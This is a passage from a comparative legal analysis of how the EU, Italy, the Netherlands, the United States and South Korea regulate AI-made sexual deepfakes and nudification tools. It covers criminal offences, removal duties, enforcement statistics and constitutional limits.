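Market-surveillance authorities in each member state are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban, while the AI Office coordinates and supervises some systems itself. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Koever. Austria had not named an authority when the ban began, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the country's Green party. *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* (Cavalli, 2026) points out that Italy's prime minister appoints the head of the responsible agency. This arrangement is uncomfortable if a tool's victims include the government's opponents.

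A victim can complain to the competent authority or go straight to court. The Commission has opened an online complaint form, but only for systems within the AI Office's remit. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, mentions exceptions in which national authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise systems. Few victims will know whether a website falls under the AI Office or a national authority.

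Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest platforms, and the regulator in a company's country of establishment supervises the others. Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead in cross-border cases. A company based in a country with a slow or understaffed regulator may therefore face little pressure, even if most of its victims live elsewhere. Enforcement of a ban on offering a product in the EU should depend less on where the company is based, because the authority in any country where people can use the product has a reason to act.

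The location of a platform's headquarters may still affect enforcement in practice. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland's AI Office is supposed to be at the forefront of enforcement because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. The office was only five months old when the ban began.

It is difficult to show that companies choose where to base their headquarters because of the regulator. Many have headquarters in Ireland, which is consistent with such a choice, but tax, language or an established workforce could also explain it. Meta and Google cannot have chosen their locations because of the AI Office, which did not yet exist. A company moving its headquarters soon after its regulator became stricter would be better evidence.

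The only one of the ten small websites that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One site is little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason, but an operator inside the EU has more to lose than one outside it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that most sexual deepfakes are on small, often offshore sites, while the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

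### What the directive asks of criminal law

Directive 2024/1385 sets only a minimum standard for national law. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have required member states to criminalise sharing the material only where someone shared it with "a multitude of end-users". The final text of May 2024 covers making it accessible to the public, which according to the preamble means potentially reaching a number of people. This is wider but may still exclude small group chats.

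Article 5 of the directive has one clause on images of sexual activity or intimate parts, which does not mention fakes, and another on manipulated material that appears to show sexual activity. If the first clause covers only genuine images, neither clause covers a nude made with a nudification tool that shows no sexual activity. Fedorczyk would read the first clause as covering fakes too, mainly to catch people who republish a deepfake that someone else made. That reading would also cover the fake nude, because the clause includes intimate parts. The wording is ambiguous, and national legislatures may interpret it differently.

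The directive does not require states to punish someone who makes a deepfake but does not share it. It probably also does not require them to punish someone who sends a fake only to the woman it depicts, to humiliate her, because its clause on threats applies only where the aim is to coerce the victim. An older directive gives children stronger protection by treating realistic sexual images of a child as abuse material even if no real child took part.

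Member states may go further, and Fedorczyk urges them to. A state that copied the directive word for word would meet its obligations but might still have no offence to charge B with.

### Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark

Italy added Article 612-quater to its Criminal Code in October 2025, ahead of the deadline. The article punishes anyone who causes "unjust harm" to another person by distributing, without consent, images, video or audio that were falsified or altered with AI and could mislead people about their authenticity. Because the material does not have to be sexual, the article can apply to a cloned voice, a fake political speech or a nude image that shows no sexual activity. This makes it broader than the directive's clause on manipulated material.

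In other respects it is narrower, since it does not cover making or keeping a fake, and its wording seems to leave out fakes made by hand in ordinary editing software. Fedorczyk points out that the article leaves unclear how a court should judge whether a picture could mislead, and whether deceiving one person would be enough. Because the article requires harm, a defendant could also argue that a particular victim suffered none.

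Before this reform, prosecutors had only Article 612-ter, an offence about leaked sexual images. Read strictly, it covers images that the victim helped make or agreed to, and that someone later shared without permission. Nudified photographs do not fit, although some Italian scholars argued for a wider reading.

In November 2023 the Amsterdam District Court interpreted the offence of producing sexual images of someone without their knowledge or consent broadly enough to cover a sexually explicit deepfake. It sentenced the person who had made and distributed the video to 180 hours of community service. New Zealand's lawyers expect their courts to refuse to extend the law in a similar way. The Dutch approach did not require new legislation, but it rests on one court's interpretation, and a defendant can reasonably complain of learning only at trial that the offence covered fakes.

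Denmark's proposal concerns a person's likeness, so it focuses on the person depicted rather than the offender's state of mind. Some member states already have rights of this kind. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) examines image rights in Germany, France and Austria and compares EU law with the American right of publicity. It concludes that EU law gives broader protection against deepfakes on social media, but that courts must always weigh this protection against freedom of expression. It also finds that "threshold obstacles" limit effective protection under both systems. Victims can enforce a right over their image without the police, but they have to find somebody to sue, as with Australia's privacy tort.

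### The rule against double punishment

One person's conduct can now lead to both a regulator's fine and a prosecution. For example, someone in an EU country might run a nudification website, use it to make fake nudes of local women and post them as advertisements. An authority could fine the operator up to €35 million under the AI Act, or up to 7% of worldwide turnover if the operator is a company. A prosecutor could also charge the operator with publishing the pictures.

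The AI Act allows for both its own penalties and national criminal penalties, but member states must respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. According to the preamble, the issue arises where a penalty under the Act is "of a criminal nature" and criminal law punishes the same conduct. A regulator's fine can therefore count as criminal punishment.

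Much depends on what counts as the same conduct. Offering software to the public and posting a picture are arguably separate acts, so the operator could be penalised for each. That argument is harder to make if a national offence covers making the picture, because using the software and making the picture are then one act. The order of events may also matter, as it does in Australia. An operator in the EU who had already been sentenced to community service would no doubt argue that the earlier sentence ruled out a large fine.

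Authorities can avoid much of this by consulting each other before they act. In the preamble, the European Union calls on the Commission and national authorities to ensure that enforcement does not create "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". A preamble guides interpretation but does not impose a duty by itself. The passage presents cooperation as a way to help companies innovate and does not mention prosecutors, whose cases raise the most serious double punishment problems.

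### A new rule or a duplicate?

In the European Parliament press notice *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the law through Parliament, welcomed "an outright ban on AI nudification apps." This overstates the ban, since a tool that reliably obtained consent would remain legal. But the ban does address a criticism Fedorczyk made before its adoption, that the AI Act banned some manipulative systems outright but treated sexual deepfakes as a "limited risk" that called only for labels, without a clear criterion for the difference.

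Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The DSA already requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, which was built into its platform, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission has an open investigation into X. If the Commission cannot enforce the DSA when the material is so clearly illegal, a further prohibition may work no better.

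This argument is strongest for tools built into large platforms. A standalone nudification website has no large public network whose risks it must assess, and it may return each picture only to the customer who ordered it. The DSA fits such a business poorly, and the 2024 directive requires states to punish people who publish deepfakes, not companies that sell the means of making them. The ban clearly prohibits these services, but it will have little practical effect until an authority enforces it. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras.

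Some evidence suggests that the older rules were not achieving their aims. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites and found 50, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Not all 50 were necessarily depicted, because "associated" includes leftover search results for pages that may never have held a picture. Eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 MEPs, the researchers found pages with a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page can exist before anyone has made an image, in which case a removal procedure has no image to remove.

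Shultz and colleagues therefore want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages, and want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to have duties too. They also want search engines to drop every result for a website once authorities have seized it, because searches for 26 MEPs still returned records of removed domains. The DSA, the GDPR and the new regulation set no fixed deadline for removal, and victims must usually find and report the pictures themselves.

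### The standard case in Italy and the Netherlands

The AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR are the same in both countries, but what the police can do about B differs.

| Act | Italy | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | No offence | Possibly an offence, on the Amsterdam court's reading |
| Keeping it | No offence under Article 612-quater | B may already be liable for making it |
| Showing it to a friend | Possibly an offence, if this counts as disclosing it | B may already be liable for making it |
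| Posting it | Offence if it causes unjust harm and could mislead | B may already be liable for making it; the offender in 2023 had also distributed the video |
| Supplying the web tool | Breach of the AI Act | The same |
| Hosting the forum | Must act once it knows of the picture, with no fixed EU deadline | The same |

In Italy, B does not commit the new offence by keeping the picture, but probably does by posting it. The picture is realistic, and the article does not require sexual activity or proof that B wanted to hurt A. But if B had captioned the picture as AI-generated, B could argue that it was not capable of misleading anybody. The transparency rules encourage labels that would support this defence. A prosecutor could reply that copies would soon circulate without the caption.

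In the Netherlands, a judge would have to decide whether B's picture is a "sexual" image, because it shows only nudity and the Amsterdam case involved an explicit video. If it is, B may be guilty even if nobody else has seen it. If it is not, B's conduct may still not be an offence after the 2027 deadline, because the directive's clause on manipulated material has the same gap for pictures that show only nudity.

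In either country, A can complain to the data-protection authority about the posting. The GDPR has a household exemption too, so A probably has no remedy under it while the picture stays on B's phone. A can also report the web tool to the national authority for the AI Act, even though B used it only once. A fine would come too late for A, but the report may help the authority prove that the tool makes pictures of identifiable people without their consent, which anonymous test pictures cannot show.

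## United States: state laws, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Constitution

The United States, like the EU, makes law at two levels, but in the US the states acted first. Beck notes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that almost every state had at least one deepfake law before Congress made publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime in May 2025. Congress left the state laws in place, so a victim may be able to use both state and federal law.

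Two limits on lawmakers matter more in the United States than in the other jurisdictions. The First Amendment protects speech, including much that is false or offensive. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the American hosting exemption, which a service keeps even if it ignores a complaint. It overrides inconsistent state laws but does not block federal prosecutions, so Congress can impose duties on platforms that the states mostly cannot.

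### Three states compared

Every state has a law against sharing genuine intimate images without consent, according to a 2025 analysis for the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), but many of those laws did not cover fakes. New York amended its existing offence to cover them, Minnesota created a new one, and Ohio still had no law specifically on deepfakes in September 2026, as Samantha Cole reported for 404 Media.

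| | New York | Minnesota | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fakes | Images "created or altered by digitization", since 2023 | Separate offence for realistic fakes, since 2023 | Only the general law on intimate images |
| State of mind | Intent to harm the person's emotional, financial or physical welfare | The offender knew or should have known that there was no consent | Intent to harm the person shown |
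| Maximum for a first offence | 364 days | 364 days, or three years if, for example, the offender posted the fake on a website | 60 days |
| Civil claim | Yes, without proof of intent to harm | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the same law |

In New York it is easier to sue than to prosecute. A victim who sues need only show that the person who shared the material knew, or reasonably should have known, that there was no consent, and a disclaimer on the material is no defence. But the civil statute covers material that is part of an "audio visual work", so a defendant might argue that it excludes a single still picture.

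Ohio's law predates current AI tools. A prosecutor could argue that a nudified photograph is an image of a person in a state of nudity. A defence lawyer could reply that the nude body is not the victim's, as Hunt argued about New Zealand's definition. This dispute would matter only if the prosecutor could also prove intent to harm.

None of the three offences applies to someone who makes a fake without sharing it. Texas, by contrast, made it a crime in 2023 to knowingly produce a sexual deepfake video without consent, and later extended the offence to still images.

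Minnesota went further against suppliers in 2026 by prohibiting nudification technology. xAI, whose chatbot Grok several states were by then investigating, sued in July to block the law under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, harshly criticizes both nudification apps and xAI, but he thinks the law is "ridiculously overbroad" and expects xAI to have the better argument. A ban on software raises a harder constitutional question than a ban on posting a picture, because the same software also makes lawful images.

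### The federal crime of publishing

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025, after the House of Representatives had passed it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without opposition. The Act created a criminal offence, which took effect immediately, and a duty on platforms, which took effect a year later. The offence is using an "interactive computer service" to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. The Congressional Research Service interprets that term to cover most online applications and services.

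The Act treats genuine images and "digital forgeries" separately. For forgeries, the elements depend on the victim's age.

| | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| What a prosecutor must prove | No consent to publication; the person had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting; no matter of public concern; harm, intended or actual | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
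| Maximum for publishing | Two years | Three years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

When the victim is an adult, actual harm is enough, without proof of intent to harm, and it can be psychological, financial or reputational. Someone who posted a fake as a joke can therefore be guilty if it distressed the victim. When the victim is a child, prosecutors must prove intent even if the fake caused harm. This difference weakens protection for children less than it seems to, because a jury would usually infer an intent to humiliate from the posting itself, and the Act leaves images that count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse to older statutes with much longer sentences.

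The definition of a digital forgery may cause more trouble. A reasonable person who views the image as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". This test resembles Italy's requirement that a fake be able to deceive, and it is stricter than Britain's, which requires only photorealism. In the first case under the Act, according to Beck, the victim could see that the pictures were wrong because they looked glossy and mismatched, and the body was unlike hers. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether such pictures qualify.

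The Act does not define "publish". Posting on a public forum plainly counts, but sending a fake to one colleague may not. The offence does not cover making, requesting or keeping a fake, or supplying the tool to make one. Congress, like Australia's Parliament, has no general power over crime, and it based the offence on its power over interstate and foreign commerce.

No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on whether the offence is constitutional. The best precedents concern genuine images. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing them, largely because it protects private information. A fake reveals no private information, and the US Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. Prosecutors will probably argue that a sexual fake injures the person shown much as a leaked photograph does. The exception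 for matters of public concern will help the law survive, but it also gives a defence to anyone who publishes a sexual caricature of a politician and presents it as comment.

### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to report an intimate image published without consent. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement of the person's good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and contact details. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", so a cropped or recoloured version may stay online until the victim reports it separately.

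The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for users' content, as well as those that publish such images as a regular part of their business. It excludes email, internet access providers and sites that mainly show material they have chosen themselves. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think it probably extends to messaging and gaming platforms. They advise companies that offer a forum only as a sideline to consider complying too, because it is unclear how broadly the regulator will read "service".

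The regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. It treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company can face civil penalties of more than US$50,000 per violation. The Act also lets the FTC act against non-profit organisations, which are usually outside its jurisdiction.

Critics have concentrated on false reports. NAAG's analysis compares the rule with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which lets people contest the removal of material they posted and allows penalties for false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard, and it protects a platform from liability for a good-faith removal even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that people will use the procedure to suppress lawful material they dislike. The Cyber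 Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this kind of abuse, shares that fear, so the objection is harder to dismiss as hostility to regulation.

NAAG's analysis overstates the law in concluding that platforms "simply must remove" whatever someone reports. The deadline applies only to valid requests about intimate images, so a platform that kept a photograph of a clothed politician online would have a good defence if the FTC challenged it. Platforms still have an incentive to delete, because they lose nothing by removing content wrongly. Nobody appears to have counted false requests, and doing so will be hard without figures from the platforms.

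### Who has faced enforcement

James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used AI to make pornographic videos, including one showing a woman with her father, which he sent to her co-workers. He threatened to circulate explicit images of the women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves. He also put the faces of local boys into videos of sexual abuse.

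In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The headline overstates the new law's role. Publishing forgeries of adults carries at most two years, so most of the sentence must rest on the other charges, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which prosecutors could have brought without the new law.

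Beck counted two other prosecutions by late July 2026, both announced on 20 May in New York. A 51-year-old is accused of posting fakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. A 20-year-old allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, some made from school yearbook pictures. Beck concludes that prosecutors have used the Act against the most prolific and persistent offenders, and doubts that it will do much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images.

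In June the Justice Department also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published fakes of famous women, and cited the Act in the notices it posted there. Italian authorities had alerted it, and French police arrested a man in Nice. In October it seized two more domains in another joint operation with France, described in its *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). Those domains sold genuine images obtained by hacking, and the announcement does not mention the Act. Because a company in Virginia runs the registry for every address ending in ".com", American authorities can take away an address even if its operator lives abroad and ignores them, though the operator may reopen under another one.

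The FTC has been less active in public. Before the removal rule took effect, it sent warning letters to at least 15 companies. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks victims to use a dedicated website to report platforms that missed the deadline. The FTC appears to have filed no lawsuits under the Act by early December. This could mean that most platforms comply, or that the FTC is still collecting complaints. A report to the FTC does less for the victim than a complaint to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, since the Act gives the FTC no power to order the quick removal of a particular picture.

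### The civil claim that Congress has not passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue. Since 2022 a different federal law has allowed people to sue over intimate images shared without consent, but it is unsettled whether that law covers fakes. NAAG's analysis gives arguments for both readings. Congress created separate offences for genuine images and forgeries and did not amend the 2022 law, which suggests that it regarded the two as different. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the same term the 2022 law uses.

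The DEFIANCE Act would let the person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it in order to share it, if the defendant knew that the person shown had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, puts the fixed damages at US$150,000, or US$250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

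The DEFIANCE Act would cover people who make sexual deepfakes, whom the federal criminal offence leaves out. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that Hilton, who believes there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, had returned to Congress to ask for a vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters must start again in the new Congress if the House does not vote before it adjourns in December. A separate bill would require platforms to remove AI-generated likenesses that the person shown has not licensed. A Senate committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

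### Images of children, real and invented

American law on abuse images of children depends on whether the child exists, which a New Zealand or British court need not ask. The federal child-pornography statutes cover photographs of real children and "morphed" pictures, in which someone has altered an ordinary photograph of an identifiable child to make it sexual. The federal obscenity statutes include section 1466A of title 18, enacted in 2003, which covers obscene pictures of any kind that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if no such child exists.

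Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is charged under section 1466A. According to the government, he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion, modified it to make explicit images, and used prompts to produce hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children. Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent such images to a minor, and investigators traced it to him. The government concedes that the images show no actual child. He faces charges of producing, distributing and possessing the images and of transferring them to someone under 16.

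On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that the possession charge could not stand. The opinion, Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, works through four Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state may not punish someone for merely possessing obscene material at home, although obscenity itself has no constitutional protection.
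- *New York v. Ferber* (1982) put child pornography outside the First Amendment whether or not it is obscene, because the pictures record the abuse of a child and their sale encourages more of it.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to punish possession of such pictures at home, for the same reasons.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that was not necessarily obscene, because producing it involves no child.

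Anderegg's pictures are allegedly obscene, as in *Stanley*, and they show children, as in *Osborne*, but no child took part in making them. The government argued that offenders use such pictures to groom children, that the pictures make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators can no longer tell generated pictures from photographs. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The Court had left room for stronger evidence of a link between virtual images and abuse, but the government offered none, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive.

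The technology has strengthened the last of the four arguments most. In a separate concurrence, Judge Lee, joined by one colleague, noted that Justice Thomas had anticipated this argument in 2002. Thomas wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if it could no longer prove that illegal ones showed real children. Judge Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, goes further and urges the Court to change the exception. Until it does, lower courts must follow *Stanley*.

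| Image | Making and distributing | Keeping at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Photograph of a real child, altered to be sexual | Crime | Crime |
| Invented child, obscene | Crime | Protected under *Anderegg*; unsettled in most of the country |
| Invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, because only the possession count was before the appeals court. A person in his position may therefore be free to keep such a picture at home but still be prosecuted for making it. The ruling also does not conflict directly with *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, in which another appeals court upheld a conviction over obscene anime pictures of children under a different part of section 1466A.

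Synthetic intimate images of real children raise a separate constitutional question. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on morphed pictures is constitutional, but it observed in 2002 that they affect real children's interests and so resemble the images in *Ferber*. Three weeks after *Anderegg*, prosecutors in Utah announced a five-year sentence for a man with digitally altered abuse material on his phone (Justice Department, *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment*, 2026). The danger for victims is indirect, because a defendant may claim that a generated picture of a real child shows an invented one, and the prosecutor must then identify the child.

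A picture of someone nude in an ordinary pose may also fall outside these statutes, which require sexually explicit conduct or at least a "lascivious" display of the genitals. New Zealand closed this gap for pictures of children in 2005. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act now covers such a picture, but only if someone publishes it with one of the listed intentions.

### Political deepfakes and two grounds of attack

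California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive AI-made election material distributed with malice in the months around a vote, and required a label on parody. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material after a report. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video site Rumble and X also sued.

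In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down both laws on different grounds. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false material with accurate information. The required label also burdened speech, since Kohls had shown that its text would fill his whole screen. AB 2655 failed because Section 230 bars states from holding platforms liable for what their users post, so the judge did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

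Minnesota's law has lasted longer, though no court has upheld it. It bans spreading a realistic deepfake of a candidate shortly before an election, on pain of criminal penalties, if the candidate hasn't consented and the intent is to hurt the candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal court to suspend the law. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused for procedural reasons. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so they probably fell outside the law, and Franson had waited 16 months before suing. X filed its own suit that April, relying on the First Amendment and Section 230.

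These cases explain why sexual deepfake laws are easier to defend under the First Amendment than political ones. Courts apply their strictest standard to laws on political speech, and they assume that voters can hear the other side. Nobody can usefully rebut a fake nude, and few such pictures contribute to public debate. Section 230 is a separate obstacle. It applies however harmful the material is, so a state law requiring platforms to remove sexual fakes could fail for the same reason as AB 2655, and only Congress could impose the 48-hour removal rule without that risk.

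### Should federal law replace state law?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause pre-empting (displacing) state laws on the same subject. It preserves "any other relevant law", so the state offences continue alongside it. The dispute over pre-emption is about state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers for a proposal to replace them with a national standard.

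Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI services cross state lines, that a small company cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and that the strictest state ends up setting national policy. Opponents, including a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in 2025, reply that Congress has rarely acted on AI and that displacing state laws without replacing them would leave people unprotected. Deepfakes are among their better examples, because almost every state legislated on them before Congress did. A President cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force must persuade a judge that the law breaches the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

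Supporters and opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws disagree less about sexual deepfakes than their debate suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate. The House version exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, and a Senate compromise exempted laws on child abuse material and laws protecting a person's likeness. Most state offences would probably have survived under either version. Civil claims like New York's, and laws aimed at software, like Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, were more at risk.

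Congress appears not to have passed a general pre-emption statute before the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses, with control starting in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, strong federal AI legislation is much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A bill that only removed state laws would struggle in the new Congress, and Trump might veto one that only added federal duties. A compromise between the two could include pre-emption, so state laws are safe for now but could be pre-empted later.

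### Are more laws more help?

NAAG's analysis argues that concurrent laws give victims more opportunities to protect themselves. The Strahler case supports this. Local police first charged Strahler with minor offences, and he went on harassing women after his release. The women got relief only when police passed the case to the FBI and he was arrested on federal charges. Freeman and Rossi expect overlapping agencies to provide this kind of backup, although here it took about six months to arrive, and much of what he did was already a federal crime.

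There is little evidence that these laws are in ordinary use. Only three prosecutions are known from the Act's first 14 months, which is few for a country of 340 million people, even allowing for the time it takes to build a case. State prosecutions may be far more common, but there seems to be no national count of these or of victims' civil lawsuits. Public officials have sometimes had more success with general state laws. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024 under California's unfair competition law, and several of the sites went offline. In July 2026, Beck reports, Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores.

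Most victims will probably use the removal procedure, because it requires no lawyer or police officer. Nobody has published how many requests platforms have received or refused since May 2026, so although victims have more legal routes, how well these work in practice is largely unmeasured.

### The standard case in Minnesota and Ohio

In the table, B lives in Minnesota or Ohio, and federal law applies in both states. The picture is realistic enough to pass for a photograph.

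| Act | Minnesota law | Ohio law | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Keeping it | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Showing it to a friend | Possibly an offence | No provable offence | No offence |
| Posting it | Offence; A can also sue | No provable offence | Offence if it harmed A |
| Supplying the web tool | Prohibited in 2026, under challenge in court | No specific law | No offence |
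| Hosting the forum | Section 230 blocks most claims | The same | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |

In Minnesota, it is enough that B should have known that A had not consented, and posting the picture on a website raises the maximum sentence to three years, more than the federal offence allows. A can also sue under state law. In Ohio, the general offence requires intent to harm, which nobody can prove, and the state civil claim depends on the same statute. A conviction there depends on a federal prosecutor, who would have to show that the posting harmed A and then decide that a single picture was worth the effort. The prosecutions so far suggest that most prosecutors would decline the case.

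A can send the forum the same removal request from either state. If the forum ignores it, A can complain to the FTC, but a foreign operator may ignore the FTC too. If the forum's address ends in ".com", the Justice Department could seize the address, though so far it has seized only those of sites devoted to such material.

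## South Korea: one broad offence and intensive policing

South Korea uses a single statute, the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, against almost everything a person can do with a synthetic intimate image. One article covers making, sharing, saving and watching such images. Police enforce the law on a large scale, and identified 1,438 suspects in deepfake cases in the year to October 2025. By comparison, only a handful of prosecutions are known under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act.

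South Korea had particular reason to act against deepfake pornography. In Security Hero's 2023 count, 53% of the people shown in pornographic deepfakes were Korean, most of them entertainers. The crime came to public attention in 2024, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for Gyeonggi Province. Two graduates of Seoul National University had made about 2,000 fakes of 61 women and posted them in Telegram groups. That August, a list of schools whose pupils were feared to be victims circulated online.

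### From distributing to viewing

South Korea's National Assembly added Article 14-2 to the Act in 2020. It applies when someone edits or synthesises a recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The fake need not look real, whereas a "digital forgery" under American law must. In a 2024 study of 124 early judgments, summarised by Baek and Park, Han Min-kyung found that most of the pictures were crude edits.

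At first, making a fake was an offence only if the maker intended to distribute it. Han found that judges read this condition strictly and that convictions often depended on it. In 2022, Jo and Jang pointed out in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women’s Sexual Exploitation ‘Deepfake’ Viewers Cannot Be Punished* that watching or saving a fake was not an offence.

In September 2024, about a month after the school list appeared, the Assembly removed the condition about distribution, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven and made it a crime to possess or view a fake. The changes took effect on 16 October.

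| Conduct | Penalty under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Making a fake | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| Distributing, selling, providing or openly displaying one | The same |
| Distributing one online for profit | At least three years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one | Up to three years, or a fine of up to 30 million won |
| Threatening someone with one | At least one year |
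| Using the threat to make the victim do something or give up a right | At least three years |

The last two rows come from Article 14-3, which covers threats. Unlike the British offence of blackmail, it applies whether the offender demands money or silence.

The possession offence also covers files saved before it took effect. One defendant had saved 195 fakes by the end of 2020, including one with a university classmate's face on a picture of a bare-breasted woman, and still had them when police seized his phone in December 2024. An appeal court acquitted him of possession because he had done nothing new with the files since it became a crime. In April 2026 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) overturned that part of the ruling. It held that possession continues for as long as a person knowingly keeps the file, so he could be punished for the two months after the law changed but not for the years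 before.

### Reports, suspects and sentences

| Period | Reports to police | Suspects identified | Share who were teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 78 | 65% |
| 2022 | 160 | 85 | 61% |
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 76% |
| January to 25 October 2024 | 964 | 506 | 81% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 | 1,438 | about 62% |

The first four rows come from police figures that Baek and Park collected. The last row combines Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) with a Korea Herald report on the suspects' ages. English-language reports usually call these suspects "arrested", but police detained only 23 of the 506 in 2024.

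Police are also solving a larger proportion of cases. They solved 48% in 2023, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), and 80% in the year to October 2025, or 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases. Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, found that police suspended 38% of their investigations under Article 14-2 in 2023, nearly always because they could not trace the suspect, compared with 11% for all digital sex crimes.

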